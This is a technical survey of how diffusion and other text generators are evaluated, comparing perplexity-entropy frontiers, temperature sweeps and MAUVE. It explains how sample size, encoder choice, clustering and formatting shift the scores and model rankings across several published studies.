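Researchers compared models by their whole trade-off between quality and variety before today's diffusion language models existed. In 2017 and 2018, many researchers generated text with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated text from human text. Most papers on GANs reported only the quality of the samples. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared GANs with ordinary autoregressive models, which are trained to predict human text, by sampling them at a range of temperatures.

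### Temperature sweeps for text GANs

One popular GAN benchmark used a small network with random weights as an artificial language. It scored samples by their average negative log-probability under that network, with lower values counted as better. An autoregressive model at temperature 1 scored 9.40, worse than every GAN, the best of which scored 6.91. At temperature 0.4, the autoregressive model scored 5.50, better than every GAN. At 0.001, it scored 4.58, even though it then produced the same sequence every time.

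Caccia and colleagues therefore paired each measure of quality with a measure of variety:

- On the artificial language, they added the negative log-probability that the generator assigns to held-out text.
- On news text, they used BLEU, the share of short word sequences in the samples that also occur in human text, together with Self-BLEU, the overlap between samples.
- Also on news text, they scored the samples with a language model trained on human text, then trained a second language model on the samples and scored human text with it. The second score gets worse when the samples leave things out, because a model trained on them can't predict what is missing.

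The autoregressive model had the better trade-off on every pair, except that a related method, cooperative training, matched it on the artificial language. On news text, the autoregressive model at a temperature of 0.8 had a BLEU of 0.32 for five-word sequences and a Self-BLEU of 0.41. LeakGAN, one of the strongest GANs, had 0.27 and 0.51, so its samples were worse and more alike. Caccia and colleagues also found that a generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as GAN training began. Some of the reported gains in quality probably came from lost variety, much as 32-bit sampling later made masked diffusion models look better than they were.

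Temperature is easy to vary, but it is not the best way to trade variety for quality. It rescales each next-token distribution separately, which removes too much variety from the beginnings of sentences. Caccia and colleagues got a slightly better trade-off by discarding samples that the generator gave a low probability, but this became exponentially slower as they discarded more.

A sweep also can't settle a comparison when the scores disagree. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) computed all their scores at several temperatures in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. On Wikipedia text, their GAN was slightly better than an autoregressive model by the Fréchet distance between embeddings, but the autoregressive samples appeared more diverse by the two language-model scores.

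### Three rankings of the same models

Pynadath and colleagues applied the method to diffusion language models, measuring quality by generative perplexity and variety by unigram entropy. They compared MDLM with Duo, which starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any of them at any step, and CANDI, which combines discrete and continuous noise. They ran all three models at three combinations of temperatures. The table gives the entropy of the samples at 64 steps, with the temperature in brackets.

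| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.42 (0.925) | 5.57 (1.0) | 5.33 (0.875) |
| Second | 5.69 (1.0) | 5.28 (0.9) | 5.58 (0.925) |
| Third | 5.32 (0.9) | 5.57 (1.0) | 5.62 (0.95) |

Each combination ranks the models differently by perplexity, and the model with the lowest entropy also changes, from CANDI in the first to Duo in the second and MDLM in the third. A tester who saw only one row would have little reason to be suspicious, because eight of the nine entropies are within one standard deviation of the human average (5.21 to 5.66 nats).

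Pynadath and colleagues describe the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other, but in the second combination they differ by 0.41 nats at 64 steps and by 0.82 at 8 steps, where Duo is at 5.07 and MDLM at 5.89. A careful tester would have questioned both 8-step values. The first combination is a better example because its entropies differ by only 0.24 nats at 64 steps.

### Drawing and reading the curves

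Pynadath and colleagues propose to replace single points with perplexity-entropy curves, which they call generative frontiers:

1. Sample each model at several temperatures, with the number of steps fixed.
2. Compute the generative perplexity and unigram entropy of each set of samples.
3. Plot entropy on the horizontal axis and perplexity on the vertical axis, and join each model's points.
4. Compare the curves at the same entropy, where lower perplexity is better, or at the same perplexity, where higher entropy is better.

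If one model's curve lies below another's everywhere, that model is better under both rules. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on where the tester compares them. Pynadath and colleagues base this choice on human text, treating the entropy range of the middle half of OpenWebText passages, 5.37 to 5.55 nats, as the most relevant.

Their paper is inconsistent about the centre of that range. The text gives a mean of 5.432 and a median of 5.471, but a figure labels 5.432 as the median. The text is almost certainly right, because the interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean, 5.21 to 5.66, is centred on 5.435, and other researchers' averages for human passages are also about 5.44. The comparison "at the median" is therefore made at the mean.

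At that entropy and 128 steps, Pynadath and colleagues report in the blog version perplexities of 57.3 for Duo, 60.6 for MDLM and 67.0 for CANDI, so Duo does best. When they instead fix perplexity at 17.54, CANDI does best because it has the highest entropy.

The second result deserves less weight because the target perplexity of 17.54 isn't a GPT-2 Large score, and the models reach it only at entropies below the human range. An interactive chart in the blog shows Duo with a perplexity of 27.4 at 4.83 nats and CANDI with 44.8 at 5.25 nats, so both need lower entropy than that to reach 17.54. CANDI wins at that target, but the samples being compared are more repetitive than most human passages.

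For all three models, the curve after 50,000 training steps nearly coincided with the curve after 1,000,000. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that 50,000 steps are enough to judge whether a new method has promise. They add that longer training is known to help on other tasks, so either models of this size stop improving or generative perplexity can't detect the improvement. In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), however, further training lowered perplexity at the same entropy, especially when entropy was intermediate or high. That check used only 128 samples per checkpoint.

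### What a lower curve implies

The argument for using the curves is that log perplexity is the sum of joint entropy and KL divergence from the scorer. If two generators have the same perplexity, the one with higher joint entropy must therefore have the smaller divergence. However, the curves show unigram entropy, so this conclusion holds only if unigram entropy ranks the generators in the same order as joint entropy.

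The upper limits that Pynadath and colleagues use to justify this assumption don't show which of two generators has the higher joint entropy. For example, generators with limits of 5.3 and 5.5 nats per token could have joint entropies of 2.6 and 2.4 nats per token, respectively. The researchers say that a better estimate of joint entropy could replace unigram entropy in the same method.

The assumption can fail badly for repeated texts. Jiang and colleagues' 1,024 copies of one human passage have a perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735 nats. On the plot, both values look better than Duo's perplexity of 57.3 and entropy of 5.432 nats. But the copies have zero joint entropy, so their divergence from the scorer equals their log perplexity, ln 6.43, or 1.86 nats per token. Duo's log perplexity is 4.05 nats per token. If its joint entropy is above 2.19 nats per token, its divergence is below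 1.86, and the plot puts the two generators in the wrong order.

Trained models provide a milder example. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*, introduced Predictive-State Flows, a model that first generates a short numerical plan for a text by diffusion and then writes several blocks of the text in parallel. They tested two versions of it at almost the same unigram entropy:

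| Version | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 22.8 | 5.164 | 0.301 |
| Reduced plan, repeated four-token sequences banned | 19.0 | 5.158 | 0.404 |
| Human text | 16.9 | 5.41 | 0.148 |

Judging by the curves, the reduced plan is closer to the scorer's distribution. But its samples also overlap more with one another, as measured by Self-BLEU, and its MAUVE is lower. At least some of the better perplexity may therefore come from lost variety across samples, which unigram entropy can't detect. This doesn't prove the ranking wrong, because Self-BLEU doesn't measure joint entropy.

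Some sampler settings act on unigram entropy directly. A frequency penalty, which penalizes tokens that a text has already used, spreads the words within each text more evenly. This raises unigram entropy whether or not different samples become more varied. *Simplex Diffusion Models* searched over several settings, including penalties of this kind, and reported the lowest perplexity each model reached above a given entropy. Its autoregressive model reached a perplexity of 9.0 with an entropy of at least 5.65 nats, which is better on both metrics than human text, with a perplexity of 15.2 and an entropy of 5.46 nats.

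### Steeper curves than the theory predicts

Log perplexity would rise by one unit for each nat of entropy if changing the temperature left the divergence unchanged and unigram entropy moved in step with joint entropy. Measured curves are usually much steeper. The slopes below for Duo, CANDI and MDLM are each calculated from two points in the blog version by Pynadath and colleagues; He and colleagues report the others.

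| Model | Rise in log perplexity per nat | Effect of 0.1 nats on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, divergence fixed | 1 | 11% |
| Duo | 1.2 | 13% |
| CANDI | 2.2 | 25% |
| Predictive-State Flows | 2.2–2.5 | 25–28% |
| MDLM | 2.5 | 28% |
| ELF-B | 3.4 | 40% |
| BD3-LM | 5–9 | 65–146% |

ELF-B is a continuous diffusion model, and BD3-LM writes short blocks from left to right but uses diffusion within each block. Duo's slope is calculated over a wider and lower range of entropy than the others, which may be why it is small. The curve for the autoregressive model from He and colleagues is less steep at lower temperatures, with a slope of about 2.1 between temperatures of 0.8 and 0.9, and 3.4 between 0.9 and 1.

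The slope has two parts:

$$\frac{\Delta \log(\text{perplexity})}{\Delta H_{\text{unigram}}}=\frac{\Delta H_{\text{joint}}/L}{\Delta H_{\text{unigram}}}+\frac{\Delta \mathrm{KL}/L}{\Delta H_{\text{unigram}}}$$

The theory assumes that the first part is 1 and the second is 0, but both assumptions are doubtful. Raising the temperature gives more weight to unlikely tokens, where a model's predictions are probably worst, so the text may move away from the scorer's distribution as entropy rises.

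Joint entropy can also rise faster than unigram entropy. Suppose a sampler always writes "big" at one place in a text, and at a higher temperature picks "big" or "large" with equal chance. Joint entropy rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the whole text. If neither word occurs elsewhere, unigram entropy doesn't change, because each text still contains one of the two words exactly once.

The published curves don't show how much each part contributes. For an autoregressive model, a tester could find out by estimating joint entropy directly from the exact probabilities the model assigns to its own samples. This method doesn't work for diffusion models because they don't provide exact probabilities.

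### When the slope decides the winner

When the slope is steep, small differences in entropy matter. *UNIFUSION*, which turns the autoregressive GPT-2 into a diffusion model, compares eleven small models on perplexity and entropy. It keeps the temperature at 1 and varies the number of steps, so it doesn't show what perplexity each model would have at another model's entropy. The last two columns below give each model's estimated perplexity at UNIFUSION-S's entropy, first with the theoretical slope of 1 and then with a slope of 2.4, which is typical of the measured slopes. All texts are 512 tokens long and were generated in 256 steps.

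| Model | Perplexity | Entropy (nats) | Adjusted, slope 1 | Adjusted, slope 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFUSION-S | 97.8 | 5.263 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| DiffuGPT-S | 117.3 | 5.279 | 115.4 | 112.8 |
| Duo | 93.4 | 5.165 | 103.0 | 118.1 |
| SEDD, masked | 60.0 | 5.012 | 77.1 | 109.5 |

*UNIFUSION* reports a perplexity 16.7% lower than DiffuGPT-S's at nearly the same entropy. The adjustment reduces that advantage to 15% or 13%. The comparison with SEDD depends on the slope. SEDD is well ahead with a slope of 1 and behind with a slope of 2.4, and the order changes at about 1.95. *UNIFUSION* correctly states that no other small model beats UNIFUSION-S on both scores, but UNIFUSION-S doesn't beat SEDD on both either. Only a temperature sweep of SEDD could show which model has the lower perplexity at the same entropy.

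The medium-sized models can be compared without adjustment because UNIFUSION-M is better on both scores. It has a perplexity of 71.5 and an entropy of 5.667 nats, compared with 90.6 and 5.647 nats for DiffuGPT-M.

### A matched comparison, step by step

He and colleagues varied the sampler settings of BD3-LM, so it can be properly compared with ELF-B. BD3-LM with blocks of four tokens has a perplexity of 23.75 and an entropy of 5.04 nats. ELF-B with 32 steps has nearly the same perplexity, 23.97, but a higher entropy, 5.16 nats.

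He and colleagues estimated BD3-LM's perplexity at an entropy of 5.16 nats by interpolating between two sampling settings. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 gave a perplexity of 37.62 at 5.138 nats, and sampling without a cut-off gave 82.09 at 5.291 nats. The target entropy lies 14% of the way from the first to the second. Moving the same fraction between the logarithms of the perplexities, 3.628 and 4.408, gives 3.740, so the matched perplexity is exp(3.740), or 42.1. ELF-B's perplexity of 24.0 is 43% lower.

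ELF-B's large lead depends on text length. He and colleagues score each text only up to its first end-of-text marker. BD3-LM's texts average 752 tokens and ELF-B's over 1,000, and shorter texts have lower unigram entropy. Matching the entropies therefore requires a less cautious setting for BD3-LM, which raises its perplexity. When He and colleagues scored only the first 512 tokens and matched the entropies again, the order reversed, with a perplexity of 22.0 for BD3-LM and 25.8 for ELF-B.

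The comparison also depends on the entropy chosen. The value of 5.16 nats comes from ELF-B's samples and is 0.25 nats below the human average of 5.41 under the same scoring rules. The perplexity of Predictive-State Flows rises from 22.8 at 5.16 nats to about 45 at 5.41 nats, compared with 16.9 for human text. The larger ELF-L has a perplexity of 23.7 at 5.28 nats, which is both lower in perplexity and higher in entropy than Predictive-State Flows with 27.6 at 5.24 nats.

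A model's perplexity at a given entropy depends on how the tester samples from it. He and colleagues' autoregressive model has a perplexity of 18.6 at an entropy of 5.16 nats when they lower the temperature, but 16.0 when they use nucleus sampling. Comparing one model's temperature curve with another's nucleus curve can therefore favour the wrong model.

*Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses a simpler form of matching, without a low reference entropy or interpolation. For each model and number of steps, it reports perplexity at the tested temperature whose entropy is closest to 5.44 nats, the human average. The match is approximate, and with a slope of 2.4, a remaining difference of 0.03 nats changes perplexity by about 7%. The paper's error bars don't include this change because they come from resampling the generated texts at the chosen temperature.

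## How stable MAUVE is across sample sizes, encoders and set-ups

Perplexity-entropy curves can't show whether a model's samples resemble one another, so testers depend on MAUVE to detect collapse across samples. But the same model can get very different MAUVE scores depending on how many texts the tester compares, which encoder turns them into vectors and how the software clusters them.

### Sample size and clustering

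Franca and Tong scored their trained generators with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 texts on each side, averaging over five subsets. Every generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024. On OpenWebText, the best and worst generators' scores were 0.62 apart with 1,024 texts but only 0.36 apart with 128.

The likely cause is the number of clusters, which MAUVE's standard software sets according to the number of texts. Jiang and colleagues used 51 clusters for 512 texts per side and 102 for 1,024, or about one cluster for every ten texts, the same ratio as in the 2021 experiments. At this ratio, 128 texts give about 13 clusters. When there are fewer clusters, each is broader and hides more of the differences between human and generated texts, so the score rises.

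A smaller sample should also make the cluster counts noisier and so lower the score, but the software's rule cancels this effect. If both sets of texts come from the same distribution, with n texts per side and k clusters, the expected KL divergence at λ = 0.5 is roughly

$$\frac{k}{4n}$$

When k is a tenth of n, this is 0.025 at every sample size, which gives a MAUVE of about 0.97. Jiang and colleagues measured almost the same value for human text, 0.960 with 512 short passages and 0.962 with 1,024 long ones. A perfect generator would therefore score about 0.96 instead of 1, and adding texts would not raise its score.

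The sample size also affects the ranking. On OpenWebText, the rank correlation between scores from 128 and 1,024 texts was 0.81, and Duo fell from fourth to eighth as Franca and Tong added texts. With 1,024 texts, Duo scores 0.609, well below the 0.780 of the model just above it, although they present its fall as an example of closely scored models swapping places. Duo's text apparently differs from human text in a way that shows up only with the finer clusters. On LM1B the ranking hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98.

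K-means starts from random centres, so MAUVE varies even when the texts and their vectors stay the same. Jiang and colleagues clustered undamaged human text and each of their deliberately damaged sets three times. The standard deviation was 0.005 for the undamaged text, 0.013 for stitched passages and 0.040 for the mixture of repetitive and stitched texts, which had an average score of 0.639. It was below 0.001 for the two sets that collapsed across samples. Scores in the middle of the scale, where many diffusion models fall, therefore seem to be the least stable. If two models each had a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.057, so a lead of 0.05 would mean little.

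### Encoders

Franca and Tong tested whether the encoder or the formula for comparing its vectors matters more. They encoded the same texts with GPT-2 Large and four other models (BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and E5), then compared human and generated vectors using MAUVE, the Fréchet distance and two distances based on pairs of vectors. With any one encoder, the four measures ranked the 16 generators almost identically, with correlations between 0.922 and 0.997 (mean 0.970).

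The 16 generators include four that Franca and Tong built to produce gibberish, and agreement on how to rank those four inflates the correlations. If those four always ranked last, a mean correlation of 0.970 over all 16 would still imply at least 0.93 over the 12 trained models.

Changing the encoder had a much larger effect, moving ELF-M, a continuous diffusion model, from second place to ninth. Pillutla and colleagues had similarly found in their follow-up that changing the representation of the text affected agreement with readers far more than changing the divergence. A Fréchet distance from the same encoder therefore adds little to a MAUVE score, and a better check is to repeat MAUVE with a second encoder.

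With the same encoder, the choice between last-token and average vectors can also change the MAUVE score. Using 32 clusters, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.958 with last-token vectors and 0.881 with average vectors for the quarter of human passages that GPT-2 Large predicted best. Unselected passages scored about 0.985 with both.

### The bottom of the scale

MAUVE can't reach zero. If human and generated texts share no clusters, KL(Q|R) is −ln(1−λ) and KL(P|R) is −ln λ. With c = 5, the points on the curve are ((1−λ)⁵, λ⁵), and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004. Periodic-400 and Jiang and colleagues' 1,024 copies of one passage both have this score.

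Scores just above this minimum are hard to tell apart. Suppose some of a generator's texts are spread over the clusters exactly as human texts are, while the rest fall into clusters that contain no human text. The formula then gives:

| Share of texts that match human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 4% | 0.009 |
| 0% | 0.004 |

A generator that improves from 4% to 20% gains only 0.04, which is about the standard deviation between clustering runs for the mixture.

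Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *DUEL* when they compared ways of sampling from BD3-LM. They generated 1,000 texts per method, filling eight positions in each of 128 passes. One method filled positions from left to right, another filled the most confident predictions first, and the third chose positions where the most likely token had the largest lead over the second most likely. MAUVE was 0.005 for all three.

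Some samples were worse than others. One left-to-right text ends with "I" repeated 264 times, while a text from the third method is garbled but recognisable as news from Poland. Unigram entropy was lower for left-to-right sampling (between 4.0 and 4.6 nats) than for the other two methods (about 4.9). A language-model judge also preferred each of those two methods to left-to-right sampling, but the MAUVE results did not support either preference.

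### Small edits to human text

Jiang and colleagues tested which faults MAUVE detects in short texts. They took the first 128 tokens of OpenWebText passages, altered them in one way at a time, and compared 512 altered texts with 512 different human texts. The table gives averages over three separate groups of passages.

| Change | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
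| None | 26.0 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| 13 tokens from another passage, in every text | 44.2 | 4.31 | 0.958 |
| The same splice in 10% of texts | 27.4 | 4.28 | 0.962 |
| Four blocks of 32 tokens reordered | 49.6 | 4.28 | 0.954 |
| Only the most predictable quarter of texts | 13.4 | 4.18 | 0.934 |
| 256 texts, each used twice | 25.9 | 4.27 | 0.887 |
| 64 texts, each used eight times | 25.7 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
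| Every space doubled | 14.3 | 3.19 | 0.073 |
| One selected text, used 512 times | 2.5 | 4.42 | 0.004 |

MAUVE barely changes when texts become locally incoherent. Replacing a tenth of each text with text from elsewhere, or reordering its blocks so that it breaks in several places, leaves the score within about 0.006 of the control. Generative perplexity detects both faults easily, rising by 70% for the splice and 91% for the reordering.

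MAUVE also largely misses one kind of partial collapse. If a generator produced only the most predictable quarter of human texts, its MAUVE score would drop by just 0.026. The standard deviation between groups for this set is 0.014, so a single test could easily miss the drop. Perplexity would fall to half the human value, which should make a tester suspicious.

Repetition across samples has a much larger effect, but only when each text occurs often enough. MAUVE falls by only 0.07 when every text occurs twice, but by 0.90 when every text occurs eight times. The difference is probably due to cluster size. The average cluster holds about 20 texts, counting both samples, so two copies of a text are a small part of a cluster, while eight identical vectors can form their own.

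A generator that draws from a larger set of texts would therefore go undetected in a sample of this size. If it could produce only 10,000 texts, all equally likely, 512 draws would contain about 13 matching pairs. That is far less repetition than in the set where every text occurs twice, although the generator's joint entropy would be only 9.2 nats for a whole text. Drawing more samples would reveal the repetition if the tester also checked directly for duplicates.

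Doubled spaces show the opposite error. The words and their order are unchanged, and many web pages would display the text exactly as before, but MAUVE falls to 0.073, almost as low as for 64 texts repeated eight times. GPT-2's tokenizer turns the extra spaces into extra tokens, so the encoder receives a very different sequence. These tokens also lower unigram entropy by more than a nat. A tester who finds a very low MAUVE should therefore check that the human and generated files have the same formatting before concluding that the generator has collapsed.

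### Conflicting scores for MDLM

Published MAUVE scores for MDLM on OpenWebText range from about 0.01 to 0.83. Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) report the lowest in *Lost in Interpolation*, where they trained the public model for another 7,000 steps as a baseline for their own method. The table compares their result with two other scores for MDLM and two for related generators. All the texts are 1,024 tokens long and scored with GPT-2 Large.

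| Measured by | Generator | Sampling steps | Texts per side | Nucleus p | Perplexity | Entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca and Tong | MDLM | 1,024 | 1,024 | official default | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Jiang and colleagues | MDLM | 1,024 | 1,024 | | 42.3 | 5.28 | 0.640 |
| Wang and colleagues | MDLM with remasking | 1,024 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 27.7 | 5.32 | 0.36 |
| Nigam and colleagues | MDLM, trained further | 64 | | | 87.3 | 5.58 | 0.0086 |
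| Turok and colleagues | BD3-LM | 128 | 1,000 | 0.9 | | 4.0–4.9 | 0.005 |

The two highest scores come from the same number of steps and texts and the same encoder, GPT-2 Large, although Franca and Tong's encoder stops after 512 tokens. The samples, however, clearly differ. Franca and Tong's perplexity of 110.5 and entropy of 5.64 nats match what Zheng and colleagues found for MDLM with 64-bit random numbers. Jiang and colleagues' lower values look more like 32-bit sampling, though nucleus sampling could have a similar effect. At least part of the gap between 0.827 and 0.640 therefore probably comes from the generators rather than the measurements.

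Nigam and colleagues' score of 0.0086 is harder to explain. It is almost a hundred times lower than Franca and Tong's, even though Nigam and colleagues' samples have a lower perplexity and nearly the same entropy. They used only 64 steps, so the sampler filled about 16 positions at a time. This produces more mismatched tokens, but those should have raised the perplexity too. Random variation doesn't explain the gap either, since three seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.0002. A larger number of texts or a difference in formatting could lower the score, but the settings in the table don't show whether either did.

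Franca and Tong report a similar case on LM1B, where the set-up was the same for every model. LangFlow had a MAUVE score of 0.009, with a perplexity of 117.7 and an entropy of 4.37 nats. Duo had a MAUVE score of 0.786, with a perplexity of 98.0 and an entropy of 4.28 nats. MAUVE can therefore be near its minimum even when perplexity and entropy look ordinary.

Small absolute changes at this level look large as percentages. Nigam and colleagues report that their method raises MAUVE over the baseline by 36% to 107%, depending on the number of steps. In the earlier calculation, doubling a score of 0.0086 would correspond to raising the share of matching texts from about 4% to 9%. The improvement may be real, but the generator's output would still be far from human text.

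Franca and Tong tested other models that Jiang and colleagues also tested, and comparing their results gives a better idea of how much the measurement itself affects the values. Each cell gives Franca and Tong's value first and Jiang and colleagues' second, all for 1,024 steps.

| Model | Perplexity | Entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 35.3 / 35.4 | 5.58 / 5.58 | 0.925 / 0.932 |
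| LangFlow | 37.0 / 36.2 | 5.25 / 5.25 | 0.818 / 0.900 |
| FLM | 62.8 / 61.6 | 5.34 / 5.34 | 0.396 / 0.253 |
| Duo | 90.8 / 77.2 | 5.43 / 5.54 | 0.609 / 0.855 |

For the first three models, the two papers report such similar perplexity and entropy that both teams probably sampled from nearly the same generator, but the MAUVE scores differ by 0.01, 0.08 and 0.14. The teams compared the samples with different human texts and gave the encoder different amounts of each text, and clustering adds some noise. Since LangFlow scores higher in one paper and FLM in the other, no fixed correction would convert one set of scores into the other. A MAUVE score from one paper can't serve as the baseline for a model tested in another, even if both papers use GPT-2 Large and 1,024 texts.

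### Tuning the sampler to raise MAUVE

Wang and colleagues argued that tuning a sampler can't inflate MAUVE in the way it inflates generative perplexity. Comparisons between samplers still rely on MAUVE. In *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers*, Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues (2026) built a model that can revise any token by predicting it from all the others. They report that it achieves a higher MAUVE than Wang and colleagues' remasking sampler while using an eighth as many network evaluations. However, its perplexity bound of 26.83 is slightly worse than MDLM's 25.20.

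Jiang and colleagues' results for RePlaid, another continuous diffusion model, test the argument. They sampled from the same trained weights in two ways, one that adds fresh noise at each step (SDE) and one that doesn't (ODE). To compare vocabulary, they estimated how many different word forms each set of samples would contain in 705,115 words.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Different word forms | MAUVE |
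|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePlaid, SDE | 17.1 | 5.28 | 37,384 | 0.685 |
| RePlaid, ODE | 22.5 | 5.33 | 42,009 | 0.620 |
| Human | 15.1 | 5.44 | 42,590 | 0.962 |

The SDE sampler scores 0.065 higher on MAUVE than the ODE sampler, but it uses 11% fewer word forms and has lower entropy within each text. The ODE sampler does slightly better on Kernel Text Discrepancy, Jiang and colleagues' own measure (0.026 against 0.028). Changing the sampler raised MAUVE and reduced variety together, which should not happen if Wang and colleagues' argument is right. This evidence is only suggestive, because MAUVE can vary by almost as much between clustering runs.

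Their remasking results support only the weaker claim that a tester can't raise MAUVE indefinitely by making text more repetitive. Milder narrowing, such as keeping only the most predictable quarter of human texts, lowers MAUVE far less.

Picking the best of several settings can raise a MAUVE score as much as a real improvement would. If a tester compares five equally good settings, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 0.04, the best score will be about 0.05 above the average of the five. Scoring new samples from the chosen setting would remove this advantage. Using fewer texts is an even easier way to raise a score, since every generator in Franca and Tong's comparison scored higher with fewer texts and no change to the sampler.

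## Published models scored with all three measures

MAUVE scores from different papers are hard to compare because the reference texts, sample sizes and sampler settings differ. Two studies from late 2026 partly avoid this problem by rescoring many published models. Franca and Tong ran eleven public models with their developers' recommended settings and got samples of a twelfth, RePlaid, from its developers. They compared 1,024 texts from each model with the same 1,024 OpenWebText passages. Jiang and colleagues scored eight models, one of them with two samplers, all at 1,024 steps.

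### Self-BLEU and the coding divergence

Franca and Tong add two measures that help identify what is wrong with a set of samples. The first is Self-BLEU, the average BLEU score over all pairs of samples. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts. It is the geometric mean of three fractions, which are the fractions of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other. For example, "The ferry left at noon today" shares three of its five two-word sequences with "the ferry left at dawn today", two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The BLEU score is therefore the cube root of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.46.

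Self-BLEU is an average over pairs, so it rises only slightly when collapse is partial. If a tenth of the samples were copies of one text, only about 1% of pairs would match, and the score would rise from 0.05, the human value, to 0.06. Self-BLEU also doesn't detect samples that make the same points in different words.

The second measure, the Jeffreys coding divergence, has two directions. Franca and Tong fit one compressor to 512 texts from each source and count the extra bits that the "wrong" compressor needs for the rest:

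$$D_{\text{coverage}}=\frac{\text{bits}_G(\text{human})-\text{bits}_H(\text{human})}{\text{bytes of human text}}$$

$$D_{\text{fidelity}}=\frac{\text{bits}_H(\text{generated})-\text{bits}_G(\text{generated})}{\text{bytes of generated text}}$$

H is the compressor trained on human text, and G is the one trained on generated text. The divergence is the average of the two values. If a generator never writes about medicine, G's training text contains no drug names, so G needs extra bits for human articles that contain them, and coverage is poor. H still compresses the generated texts well. If the generator instead invents misspelled words, H needs extra bits for them, and fidelity is poor.

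The separation isn't perfect, because a generator that writes one ordinary paragraph far too often also raises the fidelity value. Its own compressor adapts to that paragraph and the human one doesn't. The compressors also have a short context, so they are sensitive mainly to spelling and vocabulary and hardly at all to meaning. On LM1B, RDLM, a continuous diffusion model, has the best coding divergence despite a perplexity of 319.9, compared with 56.9 for human text. One of its samples includes the words "a loose wrong sheet from divernstein lilly said".

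### Twelve generators under one protocol

The table gives nine of the twelve trained generators on OpenWebText, in order of MAUVE.

| Generator | Steps | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Coding divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 | |
| Autoregressive | 1,024 | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 0.113 |
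| Plaid | 1,024 | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 0.080 |
| RePlaid | 1,024 | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.048 | 0.871 | 0.136 |
| ELF-M | 64 | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.077 | 0.862 | 0.115 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 0.117 |
| LangFlow | 1,024 | 37.0 | 5.25 | 0.049 | 0.818 | 0.179 |
| Duo | 1,024 | 90.8 | 5.43 | 0.044 | 0.609 | 0.140 |
| FMLM | 32 | 45.1 | 5.18 | 0.137 | 0.343 | 0.260 |
| CoBit-M | 256 | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 0.456 |

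Perplexity and MAUVE rank the twelve models almost independently, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Ranking the models by how close their perplexity is to the human value of 17.1 gives the same order, because every trained generator is above that value. Ranking them by how close their entropy is to the human value gives a correlation with MAUVE of only about 0.1.

The ranking of models also depends on the choice of distance. Franca and Tong computed six measures of the difference between human and generated text, and four models each came first on at least one. The autoregressive model had the best average rank, RePlaid the second best, and CoBit-M the worst.

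The table compares released models that differ in size as well as method. Plaid has 1.3 billion parameters, ELF-M 342 million and MDLM about 170 million, so Plaid's good scores may be due as much to its size as to its design.

Texts scored under a shared protocol can still differ in format. In the LM1B samples that Franca and Tong print, the human passage and the texts from most models contain markers between sentences, but LangFlow's texts do not. This difference may explain LangFlow's very low MAUVE score on LM1B, since Jiang and colleagues found that doubled spaces alone sharply lowered the score of human text.

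### CoBit-M repeats itself across samples

CoBit-M, which generates text as a stream of bits, has the lowest perplexity of the twelve models. Its entropy of 5.39 nats is within the middle half of values for human passages. A tester with only these two scores would probably call it the best model in the table.

CoBit-M's Self-BLEU of 0.545 is eleven times the human value. If this came only from copies of a single text, that text would have to make up about 72% of the samples, but the actual overlap seems more varied. Franca and Tong print one CoBit-M sample, picked at random, and it repeats a run of political headlines, including one about a Vietnamese airline. Part of that headline also appears in their phrase-bank generator, which uses only the 5,000 most common five-token phrases in OpenWebText. The headlines are therefore boilerplate from a news site that recurs throughout the corpus.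 CoBit-M has probably learned to write such boilerplate far too often, though a single sample can't show how often.

Boilerplate of this kind would also explain the good scores. GPT-2 Large can easily predict a long list of headlines the second time it occurs, and the list contains enough different words to keep entropy high. MAUVE falls because too many samples land in the same few clusters.

CoBit-M's text appears to differ from human text in both directions of the coding divergence, fidelity and coverage. Its two values average 0.456 bits per byte. No trained generator has a coverage value above 0.48, so CoBit-M's fidelity value must be at least 0.43. That fits a generator that overuses some real text and leaves out much of the rest.

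### RePlaid has poor perplexity and good MAUVE

RePlaid is nearly the opposite case. Its perplexity is four times that of human text, yet its MAUVE is the third highest and its Self-BLEU is normal. It also has the best Fréchet distance of the twelve models and the best score on a comparison of short character sequences.

A likely reason is that RePlaid's texts cover the right subjects in the right proportions but contain local errors. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on altered human text, such errors raised perplexity but hardly changed MAUVE, so a poor perplexity matters even when MAUVE is high. The same explanation fits MDLM, which has a perplexity of 110.5 and a MAUVE of 0.827.

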